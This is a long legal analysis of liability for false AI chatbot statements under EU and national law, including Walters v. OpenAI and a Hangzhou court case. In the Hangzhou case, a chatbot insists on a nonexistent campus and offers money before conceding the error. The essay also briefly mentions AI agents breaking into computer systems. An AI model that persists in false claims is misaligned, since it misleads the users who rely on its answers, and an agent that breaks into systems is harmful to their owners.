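A Rhode Island bill of 2025 reportedly presumed a mental state. This could matter a great deal in US defamation cases, where public figures must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A developer has usually never seen the sentence its model produced, and it is doubtful whether a model knows anything in the legal sense. A presumption of causation does not solve this problem, and presuming a mental state raises another, because it is unclear what evidence would rebut it. Such a statute should at least specify whether it refers to the state of mind of the developer's staff or treats the model as if it had one.

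### Wording a presumption of fault

Under the simplest presumption of fault, once Tervane showed that the reply was false and had caused it to lose a contract, the developer would have to prove that it had taken proper care. Tervane would already hold the evidence it needs. But every current model makes some false statements, however careful its developer is, so developers would have to defend their testing after every harmful error. The defence could easily cost more than Tervane's profit on a €12,000 contract, and many developers would settle weak claims to avoid that expense.

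It seems better to require some further sign that the developer was careless. A clause could read as follows:

> Where a claimant proves that a developer's system made a false statement that caused damage, the court shall presume that the developer failed to take due care and that this failure led to the statement, if the developer:
> (a) does not produce, when the court orders it, an adequate impact assessment covering statements of that kind;
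> (b) disobeys an order to disclose test results or complaint records; or
> (c) did not act within a reasonable time on a complaint about the same falsehood.
> The developer may rebut either presumption.

The clause presumes both fault and causation because Tervane needs both. Similarly, under the draft Directive, a court could presume fault under Article 3 and then rely on that presumption to presume causation under Article 4.

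A developer could fairly object that the court draws two conclusions from one missing document, when the developer may have tested its system well and recorded the results badly. The Commission excluded paperwork failures from its presumption for much the same reason. However, an impact assessment is more than paperwork, because preparing one gives the developer a chance to find and correct errors. This answers the objection only if the assessment concerns the type of error at issue. The lack of a study on medicines is weak evidence of how carefully the developer handled accusations against firms, which is why the clause refers to "statements of that kind".

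Point (a) requires the developer to produce the assessment, so Tervane does not have to prove that none exists. This works only if courts can order disclosure for every type of system. To keep costs down in small cases, the statute could limit the first order to the assessment, test results on the relevant kind of statement, and complaints about the claimant. It should also state how much evidence the developer needs to rebut the presumption, which the draft left to each country.

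The clause applies based on the harm and the developer's conduct, whether or not the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk. A study that Parliament's research service published in September 2024 similarly proposed that the draft Directive also cover general-purpose and other "high-impact AI systems", as well as software, and that a regulation on software liability eventually replace it. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas each country would have had to write the draft Directive's rules into its own law.

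### Whether the draft was too weak or unnecessary

In the Commission's consultation, which drew 233 responses, consumer organisations, citizens and academics strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, as well as an easier burden of proof. The Commission offered less than they had asked for. From their point of view, the draft's main weakness is that victims still had to prove fault and usually lacked the evidence to do so. The Tervane case suggests that this criticism is right.

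The Commission replied that it would ease the burden of proof first and then consider strict liability in a review five years after the deadline for national laws. That deadline was two years after the draft entered into force, so victims would have waited seven years for the review alone. The Commission also argued that AI products that could put the public's life, health or property at risk were not yet widely available, though OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. A better reply is that the draft set only a minimum, so any country could have kept or introduced rules more generous to claimants, including a full reversal of the burden of proof.

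Others thought that the EU did not need the draft. Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reports that Parliament's internal market committee rejected it on 20 May 2025 by 32 votes to 15. There was a reasonable argument for waiting, since neither the new Product Liability Directive nor most of the AI Act applied yet. But experience with these laws will not close the gaps that are already visible in their texts, such as the lack of a claim for Tervane under either one.

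Voss, who was in charge of the draft in Parliament, defended it mainly as a way to harmonise the law. Stieffatre, in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, quotes him as saying that the member states had 27 different liability laws and that "perhaps we could combine them all". The Commission had made a similar economic case, estimating that harmonisation would add between about €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025 by reducing legal uncertainty for businesses.

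This estimate seems optimistic for the text the Commission proposed. A developer selling in all 27 countries would still have faced 27 definitions of fault, different rules on recoverable losses and possibly stricter national presumptions. The draft would have made some lawsuits easier to win but done much less to make the law uniform. Voss said that lawmakers should consider dropping the text if it added no value.

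### The withdrawal

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft. Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI Liability* (2025), a law firm's commentary, quotes the Commission's reason as "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. It formally withdrew the draft on 6 October. Between those dates, Parliament's legal affairs committee received a study of the decision that it had commissioned from the director of a European research centre on robotics and AI regulation. Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* covered the study. The committee also planned a vote on whether to challenge the withdrawal, according to MLex's *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week*, but the draft remained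 withdrawn.

Critics suspected other motives. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* links the withdrawal to pressure from big technology companies after the 2024 American election, though it adds that the draft was "always on shaky ground" in Europe. Stanciuc's report describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. These explanations are compatible with the official one, because a Commission that wanted fewer rules had little reason to keep pressing governments to agree.

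### What national courts can do without the draft

Since the withdrawal, claims based on fault depend on national tort law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Some lawyers think little was lost, because national courts can already infer fault or causation from circumstantial evidence. German courts, for example, normally infer that a driver who ran into the car in front was careless, because carelessness typically causes such accidents. The driver can defeat the inference by showing a serious possibility that something else happened. In a 2017 vaccine case, the EU's Court of Justice also allowed national courts to rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence, although medical research had neither proved nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the illness.

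This method suits repeated errors better than isolated ones. If the chatbot accuses Tervane of forgery in nine out of ten conversations after three complaints, a judge can reasonably infer that the developer did not deal with the complaints properly. A single invented accusation does not support the same inference, because even a carefully tested model sometimes produces one. Unlike the rear-end collision, such an accusation has no typical cause that points to carelessness.

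Another German rule may be more useful to Tervane. When only the defendant knows the relevant facts, a court can expect it to explain them, and may accept the claimant's allegation if the defendant says nothing. A developer might have to describe how it tested replies about small firms. But it would not automatically have to hand over the underlying files, and Tervane might struggle to show that the description was incomplete.

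In 2022 the Commission expected courts to adapt existing rules case by case to reach fair results, but it objected that neither victims nor businesses could predict the outcome. This is a serious disadvantage for a small firm that has to decide whether to sue before any court has ruled on a similar case. National courts may well produce good rules over time, but the first claimants will have to sue without knowing what those rules will be.

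### Calls for revival and the Digital Fairness Act

In October 2026, members of Parliament pressed the Commission to bring the draft back, including in parliamentary question E-10-2026-003743. The Commission defended the withdrawal in the plenary debate that split the Socialists and Greens from the centre-right. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the draft but met "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments are represented. Síkela added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, answered this argument in an interview the same month, saying that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims and that fault and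 causation remain difficult to prove.

Both points are accurate, but Síkela's does not address Benifei's. Governments' reluctance is the more practical objection, and there was no sign in the October debate that it has faded.

A revived text might also focus on risks other than false statements, since much of the debate in 2026 concerned AI agents that break into computer systems. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Rules written with break-ins in mind could easily repeat the draft's limits on disclosure or its exclusion of advice, which matter much more for false statements than for hacking.

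The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but it fills little of the gap. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would regulate how businesses treat consumers and replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's existing law on misleading and aggressive selling. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes new rules on manipulative website design, influencer marketing and personalised prices, backed by fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) notes that the proposal also covers AI agents that act on people's behalf. Pliauškaitė's summary of the proposal's subjects, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, does not include liability for AI output.

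Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that, before publishing the proposal, the Commission asked for views on a more relevant change. It would have reversed the burden of proof when consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty obtaining the information they need to prove a trader's wrongdoing. That describes the warfarin patient's problem well. But even a complete reversal in consumer law would not help Tervane, because it is a business and bought nothing from the developer.

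Consumer law may still help in some cases. The existing directive prohibits false information that is likely to influence a consumer's purchase, and lets a court treat a trader's factual claim as inaccurate if the trader cannot support it. It also entitles consumers to compensation for harm from unfair practices. The proposal would largely keep the directive's substance. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommends ibuprofen that the pharmacy sells, the patient could argue that the false assurance was a misleading commercial practice.

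A developer that advertises its chatbot as reliable could also face a claim over the advertisement. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal expressly treats continuing to use a service as a decision that the law protects, so a user might not need to have bought anything. However, the claim would concern the developer's promises about its product, not what the chatbot told the homeowner about Tervane. Parliament and the governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

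## Using the presumption of defect in EU product law

The EU gave up the Commission's presumptions for claims based on fault, but it adopted similar ones for claims about defective products. The Product Liability Directive, which the European Parliament and Council passed in October 2024, imposes strict liability. Claimants must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the Directive covers, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove fault. Article 10 lets a court presume the defect, the causal link or both.

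Wagner (2025), in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, finds it puzzling that industry accepted these presumptions, along with new disclosure duties, without visible resistance. One reason, Wagner suggests, may be that the 1985 directive on defective products, which the new one replaces, never led to the flood of claims that companies had feared.

### Which products the Directive covers, and from when

If the pharmacy launches its chatbot in January 2027, the Directive can apply, because it covers products that reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December. Since the 1985 directive still covers products from before 9 December, neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

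The launch date matters because the new Directive expressly lists software as a product. Its recitals mention AI systems and say that software counts whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The 1985 text did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether the text covered it. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, argued that it did not, because a program is not a movable object.

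A chatbot launched in 2025 can fall under the new rules if a later update substantially modifies it. Where safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. Replacing the model might meet this test, but a developer could argue that the new model makes fewer mistakes. If that is true, the older, weaker rules may still apply.

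A directive also needs national legislation, which the member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In the first days of December it was unclear how many of the 27 would be ready. This matters to the patient because he cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If his country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A judge might read an old statute on "movables" as covering software, but it would be much harder to read a new presumption into it. The patient could then bring a second lawsuit, against the state, for the loss its delay caused him.

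### Who counts as the manufacturer

The Directive treats a company as a product's manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name on the product. The pharmacy probably qualifies because its logo appears in the patient's chat window. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures somebody. The developer is also liable if its model, as a component, made the chatbot defective. The patient can then claim the whole sum from either company and leave the two to settle their shares.

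If the developer is based outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or its authorised representative. A distributor becomes liable only if the claimant cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the pharmacy had built its chatbot on such a model, the pharmacy, not the model's developer, would be liable for the model's defects. A developer loses the exemption by charging for the software, or by taking users' personal data in exchange for it and using that data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

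The pharmacy might argue that it supplied a service, since the Directive does not cover services as such. A pharmacist who answers the same question by telephone provides a service and is liable only under national law. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes to distinguish products from services by asking who uses the software. A court would consider who chose the software for the task, who decided when to run it, who typed the input and who was first to check the output. The pharmacy picked the model, but the patient chose to ask a chatbot instead of telephoning and did everything else himself, so on this test he used a product.

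The result changes if a pharmacist puts the question to the chatbot and passes on the reply. The pharmacy then provides a service, though the developer still supplies a product. Whether the pharmacy escapes product liability may depend on who built the software. In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice applied product liability to a hospital operator that had made a defective fluid for its own use in transplants. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a heated mattress made by another company burned a patient during surgery, and the Court did not treat the hospital as its producer. The Institute thinks the *Veedfald* rule could extend to software that a company develops for its own services, but it is unsure whether the Court would agree where the software and the service are closely integrated.

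### Whether a false answer is a defect or only information

The most serious objection to the patient's claim comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). The case concerned an Austrian newspaper column by an expert in herbal medicine, which recommended applying grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused her severe pain, and she sued the publisher under the rules on defective products.

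The Court held that the newspaper was not defective. A defect must lie in the characteristics of the product, and the advice concerned neither the newspaper's presentation nor its use. The Court treated the advice as a service that the newspaper merely carried, and thought services needed their own legislation. The reader could still bring a fault-based claim under national law. As Mantrov explains, the publisher might have been strictly liable if the ink had injured her skin, and it made no difference whether the publisher controlled the text.

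A developer can argue that a chatbot's answer is no different from the newspaper's advice, since the patient, like the newspaper reader, came to harm by following bad advice. The European Parliament and Council stated in recital 13 of the new Directive, written three years after *Krone*, that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product" and excluded the content of digital files such as e-books. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* notes that AI companies might use *Krone* to make this argument. The publisher of a drug handbook that omits the warfarin interaction is liable only for fault, and it isn't obvious why a developer should face stricter liability for the same omission.

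The patient can reply that the pharmacy's chatbot did more than carry somebody else's advice. In *Krone*, any other newspaper that printed the column would have contained the same error, so the error did not depend on the newspaper as a product. The error about ibuprofen could depend on how the developer trained the model, how the pharmacy configured it and whether the software checked its answer against a list of drug interactions, all of which are characteristics of the product. Recital 13 also states that software can cause damage "through its execution".

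Much software can injure people only through information. The European Law Institute gives the example of an app that examines a photograph of a user's skin and wrongly tells her that a cancer is nothing to worry about. It classifies the app as a product. If every output were mere information, such an app could hardly ever be defective, and it would make little sense for the recitals to list AI systems as products. The recitals also treat live traffic data in a navigation system as part of the product. MLex mentions this example as a possible answer to the developers, because an AI model could similarly be a component that allows a larger product to work.

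The Institute would draw the line between information that a system displays and information that it generates. It illustrates this with three versions of the horseradish case, set on a social media platform:

- A user posts a recipe with a typing error, and the platform shows it unchanged. This is information, as in *Krone*.
- The platform's AI system composes a recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong. The system's own operation caused the injury, so the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system.
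- Several users have posted the correct time, but the system has learned to show only the recipe with the longest one. The system did not write the recipe, but its faulty selection caused the injury, which could again make the platform liable.

This seems the best reading of the Directive because it keeps the exclusion of information without removing most harmful AI output from the law, and it is compatible with *Krone*. Piotr Machnikowski, a main contributor to the Institute's paper, had earlier written in *Product Liability for Information products?* that the Court reached the correct result, though not all of its arguments were right.

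The line will sometimes be hard to apply. If the pharmacy's chatbot quotes a faulty leaflet word for word, it displays information, but if it paraphrases the leaflet, it arguably generates a new answer with the same mistake. The patient would need the retrieval records to know which happened. He might also lose on this point, because the Court of Justice has not ruled on generated text and a court in Hangzhou, China, has declined to treat it as a product.

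### What makes an answer unsafe

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. The test concerns safety, so a chatbot that merely gives useless answers is not defective. The court must consider the product's foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users, here customers taking medicines. If the pharmacy advertises the chatbot as a way to avoid dangerous drug combinations, the court must also consider the chatbot's failure to prevent them.

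A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes does not determine whether the chatbot is defective. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The pharmacy's terms of use cannot exclude liability either.

The European Law Institute points out that the patient does not have to examine the code or show how the developer could have written it better. But his injury alone does not prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect software to be free of all errors. The court has to decide how many errors make the software defective.

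Suppose an expert puts the warfarin question to the chatbot in 1,000 wordings and receives four dangerous answers. The developer will emphasise the other 99.6%. However, the interaction is well known and the software could look it up in a database, so patients may reasonably expect the chatbot to get it right almost every time. The same error rate might be acceptable for an interaction that researchers discovered a month ago. The average error rate over all questions is a poor guide because it could hide a serious weakness in the answers that matter most.

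The developer can object that this compares its chatbot with an ideal one. Under the Directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The Institute adds that it is still disputed whether courts may weigh a product's benefits, or the cost of making it safer, against its risks. For a warning about a common painkiller, the dispute should make little difference, since checking a database costs little compared with a hospital stay.

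### Getting the evidence

Article 9 gives the patient more than the withdrawn draft on AI liability would have, because it covers all products, not just high-risk AI. He has to sue first and present enough evidence to make his claim plausible. A screenshot of the chat, a hospital letter and a medical reference on the two drugs should be enough. The court then orders disclosure within the same limits as under the draft, and it can require the defendant to present technical material in a form the patient can understand.

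According to the recitals, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling information it already holds. For example, the court could order the pharmacy to produce a table of all conversations in which customers mentioned both a blood thinner and a painkiller. But, as under the draft, it could not order disclosure of results from tests that nobody ran.

The duty applies only to defendants, so if the patient sues the pharmacy alone, the Directive does not help him obtain the developer's files. He should normally sue both. The companies can also request evidence from him. They would probably want his full chat history, to see whether he told the chatbot that he took warfarin, and medical records showing whether he had used ibuprofen before.

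### The five presumptions

The patient may be unable to prove the defect or the causal link even with these documents. Article 10 offers him five presumptions, and the defendant may rebut any of them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
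| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or the causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

If the pharmacy withholds its chat logs after the court orders disclosure, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The pharmacy can rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as an independent test of the same version.

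The presumption based on a broken safety rule could be powerful if the chatbot counts as a medical device. The patient would then have to show that it does not meet the safety requirements for such devices. According to the recitals, the presumption also applies to a system that lacks the logging function the law requires. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not help the earliest claimants, because those requirements do not apply before December 2027.

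The recitals' example of an **obvious malfunction** is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, where nobody disputes that there was a defect. A fluent answer about ibuprofen fits less naturally, because the software ran as usual and only someone who knows about the interaction would notice the mistake. The patient could try this argument, but he should not depend on it.

**Typical damage.** Once the patient has proved the defect, he can use this presumption to link it to his bleeding. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people taking warfarin alone has a stomach bleed in a given week, compared with 3 in 1,000 of those who also take ibuprofen. Ibuprofen then accounts for two of every three bleeds among people who take both, or about 67%. A German court might find this insufficient, as with the missing filter in the earlier example. With the presumption, the patient should succeed, because a warning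 about this combination is meant to prevent stomach bleeding.

The presumption also helps the patient prove that the answer led him to take the tablets. The European Law Institute warns that causation can be hard to prove when software only prompts a person to act. To rebut the presumption, the companies would have to show, for instance, that he had been taking ibuprofen for days before he asked.

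The presumption for excessive difficulty is the one most obviously suited to AI. The patient has to argue, but not prove, that proof is excessively difficult. As under the draft, he does not have to explain how the model works. He then only has to show that the defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals contrast this with the high degree of probability that national courts often require.

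Manufacturers can reasonably object to the courts' power to presume both defect and causation at once. If there is a 60% chance that the chatbot was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the bleeding, the chance that both are true is only 36%. The court could therefore hold the pharmacy liable even though the pharmacy is probably not responsible. But ordinary civil trials have the same weakness wherever judges assess each element separately, and the manufacturer is better placed than the patient to produce evidence that resolves the doubt. The manufacturer can also challenge the claim that proof was excessively difficult, for example by showing that the disclosed test results answer the question.

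The developer has some defences under the Directive even if the patient proves, or the court presumes, every element of the claim. It can avoid liability by showing that its model became unsafe only because of the chatbot's design or the pharmacy's instructions. The defence that a defect arose after launch is narrow for software that the manufacturer still controls.

A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence is unlikely to succeed for false answers about medicines, since specialists have known for years that language models produce them. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may exclude it for further categories of products where this serves the public interest.

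### What the patient can recover

The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used the property only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work at all. If a chatbot gives a homeowner the wrong instructions for draining a radiator and the water ruins the floor, the Directive covers the damage. If the chatbot gives a command that deletes family photographs, the Directive covers the cost of recovering them.

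The claimant can recover all financial losses that result from such damage, and compensation for pain and suffering where national law allows it. Wagner notes that the new Directive removes the €500 threshold for property damage and member states' option to cap liability.

Suppose the patient lost €3,000 in wages and would receive €5,000 for pain under national law. The pharmacy points out that the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet warned people on blood thinners to ask a doctor first. The court may reduce his compensation if he was careless, and a 25% reduction would leave him with €6,000 of the €8,000. It cannot reduce his compensation on the ground that his doctor should also have warned him. The patient has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible.

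### Why Tervane has no claim

Tervane cannot claim because it is a company, but a self-employed installer who had lost the €12,000 contract could not claim the lost profit either. That would be a purely financial loss, which the recitals exclude along with privacy infringements and discrimination. The homeowner's extra €2,000 and most losses from bad financial advice are excluded for the same reason. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The Directive's ban on excluding liability by contract does not prevent this, because the ban applies only to damage that the Directive covers.

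An unusual exception would arise if the installer developed clinical depression after the accusation, because that would be a personal injury. She could then claim for treatment and for income she lost because she was too ill to work, but not for income she lost because customers believed the chatbot. She would also have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to endanger people's mental health by accusing them of crimes. The case would be difficult, but it would not fail merely because she never used the chatbot.

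A member state that wants to help Tervane could probably extend its product liability law to companies. In *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), the Court of Justice allowed France to apply strict liability to damage to professional property, which the 1985 directive did not cover. The new Directive likewise does not regulate compensation for companies, although it forbids member states to change the level of protection for natural persons. However, a law that covered damage to reputation would also have to protect freedom of expression, which product law was not designed to do.

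Wagner considers this a reason to leave such cases to national law, where courts can weigh a person's reputation against constitutional freedoms. Wagner therefore saw no good reason for a separate AI liability directive, even though the directive would have mattered mainly for discrimination, personality rights and purely financial loss. The argument is convincing about how to define the wrong, but it does not justify letting a patient obtain the developer's test results when a defamed firm may be unable to.

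## Rebutting the presumption

How strict a presumption is depends on what evidence can rebut it. Suppose the company behind the chatbot that accused Tervane has no impact assessment, so the court presumes that the developer took too little care. If the developer could rebut this by citing a line in its terms of use, the presumption would help Tervane very little. If it had to prove that its system never makes false statements, no developer could succeed, and the presumption would amount to strict liability. The standard for rebuttal matters most in claims based on fault, since care is no defence under the Product Liability Directive.

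### What a developer can offer

| Evidence | When it shows care | How it becomes a paper exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | They covered the same kind of statement, and the developer acted on the results | The developer files a general accuracy score |
| Warnings | The user saw one that fitted the question and could check the answer | The same sentence appears under every reply |
| Safeguards, such as filters | The developer counted false statements with and without them | The developer proves only that it installed them |
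| Prompt correction | The falsehood stopped | The developer blocks one wording, and other wordings still produce the accusation |
| Compliance with a standard | The standard demands results on false statements | The standard demands only policies and records |
| No better design | The developer compared its system with alternatives available at release | The developer compares it only with weaker products |

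Prompt correction can't show that the developer took care before the first complaint, so it is no answer for the customers Tervane lost earlier.

Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, advises AI companies to build a "litigation-ready compliance record" of incident logs, dated versions of their warnings and documented complaint procedures. This is sensible advice, and courts need such records, but a company can keep perfect records on a system that invents accusations every day. A judge could ask whether a careless developer could have produced the same document. A careless developer could easily produce terms of use, but would find it much harder to produce a test showing that a filter reduced invented accusations from 12 to 3 in 1,000 questions, because it would have had to build the filter and run the test.

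### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known American judgment on a chatbot's false statement arose from a request for a summary. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington state's attorney general. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's case note, recounts that ChatGPT summarised the complaint correctly when Riehl pasted in parts of it. When he then gave it a link, ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents on the internet. He persisted, and it described a lawsuit that accused the foundation's treasurer, named as Mark Walters, of embezzlement. Walters is a radio host and never held that post. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the story was false, and he did not publish it.

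Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County decided for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds.

The court held that the reply had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't read the link and that its knowledge cutoff was before the lawsuit began. He had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew ChatGPT had produced false information before, and had the real complaint. The court also found that he did not believe the reply. Walters (2025) disputed this in *Plaintiff’s Brief in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoting Riehl's testimony that the output was "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting" Walters until the head of the foundation corrected him.

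Under Georgia law, a publisher is at fault if it takes less care than a reasonable publisher with the usual skill of the profession. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, and he did not try to rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in avoiding such errors. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described training on enormous amounts of data, further training on human feedback, and warnings at sign-up, in the terms of use and under the text box. Walters argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was negligent. The court replied that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every error however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to meet a stricter constitutional standard of fault, which he could not do without showing negligence.

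His claim for damages failed. Georgia law presumes damage when somebody falsely accuses a person of a crime, but the court held that he had rebutted that presumption by testifying that the reply did him no harm. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The judgment is weaker evidence of what counts as sufficient care than its outcome suggests. Walters had the burden of proof and brought no evidence on this point, so OpenAI's account was unopposed. If the law had presumed fault and required OpenAI to disprove it, the question of fault would have been open. In its memorandum, OpenAI described its efforts but gave no figure for how often ChatGPT invented accusations or how much those efforts had reduced them.

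The comparison with the rest of the industry is also weaker than it sounds. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman points out that because OpenAI is the largest company in the field, it essentially sets its own standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller rivals may not. In the American negligence case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an inexpensive precaution. Georgia's test for defamation gives more weight to professional custom. A statute that presumes fault should follow *The T.J. Hooper* and treat custom only as evidence.

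### How much a warning should count

In *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings counted both as a reason why the reply did not state facts and as evidence that OpenAI had taken care. According to a commentary from AEI, an American think tank, giving warnings this weight is welcome because it encourages companies to disclose their products' problems. That argument has some merit, since a user who expects errors is more likely to check. But Goldman points out that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, hardly any claim can succeed.

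Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says she doesn't know whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. His brief also cited *Smith v. Stewart*, a Georgia decision under which the label "fiction" does not protect a novel if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing a real person. The comparison with fiction is persuasive because people consult chatbots for facts, and it is more persuasive now than in 2023. Tedone (2026) argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that as people come to trust AI, courts will find it harder to say that a reasonable user does not read its answers as fact, regardless of any disclaimer.

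A pending case resembles Tervane's much more closely. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Wolf River claims between $110 million and $210 million in damages. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to the state courts. If Wolf River proves that customers cancelled because of the overview, it will be hard to argue that no reader took it seriously.

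The weight given to a warning should therefore depend on its effect in the particular case. Riehl had the real complaint and compared the reply with it. The homeowner had nothing to compare the reply with, because the newspaper article did not exist, and Tervane never saw the notice. A specific warning, such as "no court record found for this claim", would have been more useful to the homeowner, but a developer that can tell when an accusation has no source can usually withhold the accusation.

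### The nonexistent campus

A court in China has gone further in defining what a careful developer must do. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and the chatbot described a campus that does not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after he supplied information from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025 and neither side appealed, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons.

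The promise of money did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, the company had not used it to make offers, and the user could not reasonably rely on what it generated.

The claim over the campus depended on whether the chatbot was a product, which would have meant strict liability, or a service, which required the user to show fault. China's rules on generative AI call it a service. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in Zhejiang province's legal newspaper, lists four further considerations. The chatbot had no specific purpose to check its quality against. Information is not normally dangerous in itself. The provider could not sufficiently foresee or control what the chatbot generated. Strict liability might also hold back the industry.

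The argument from inspection is good for a general-purpose chatbot, but it would not cover a pharmacy's chatbot, which anyone can test on known drug interactions. The argument from control conflicts with the Munich court's view of Google. Xiao Wan, who heads a division of the Hangzhou court, defended the result in the same newspaper, arguing that a fault rule lets judges raise the standard of care as the technology improves. This flexibility is probably the rule's main attraction, but it depends on courts testing the developer's evidence closely.

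The user claimed only financial loss, so the court could not treat the harm as wrongful in itself and had to find a breach of duty. It examined three duties:

- **Prohibited content.** The provider must strictly screen out toxic, harmful and illegal material. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, calls this a duty to achieve a result.
- **Notice of limits.** It must tell users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and add a direct warning at the right moment when major interests are at stake.
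- **Reliability.** It must use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate, but need not guarantee accuracy. Services in fields such as healthcare must meet a higher standard.

The provider passed because it had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and because it used retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. CTILS adds that the court relied on the provider's evidence of several layers of safeguards and on the security filings and assessments that China requires. The user had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply, and the court found that the false answer had not materially influenced his decision.

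On these facts the dismissal was right, because the plaintiff had proved no loss. The finding on care is less persuasive. A security filing has little to do with whether a chatbot makes up university campuses. Retrieval is relevant, but the page that settled the dispute was on the university's own website, where a retrieval system might have been expected to find it. The published accounts mention no evidence of how often retrieval prevented such errors or why it failed here. If a presumption had required the provider to persuade the court, the court would naturally have asked about both.

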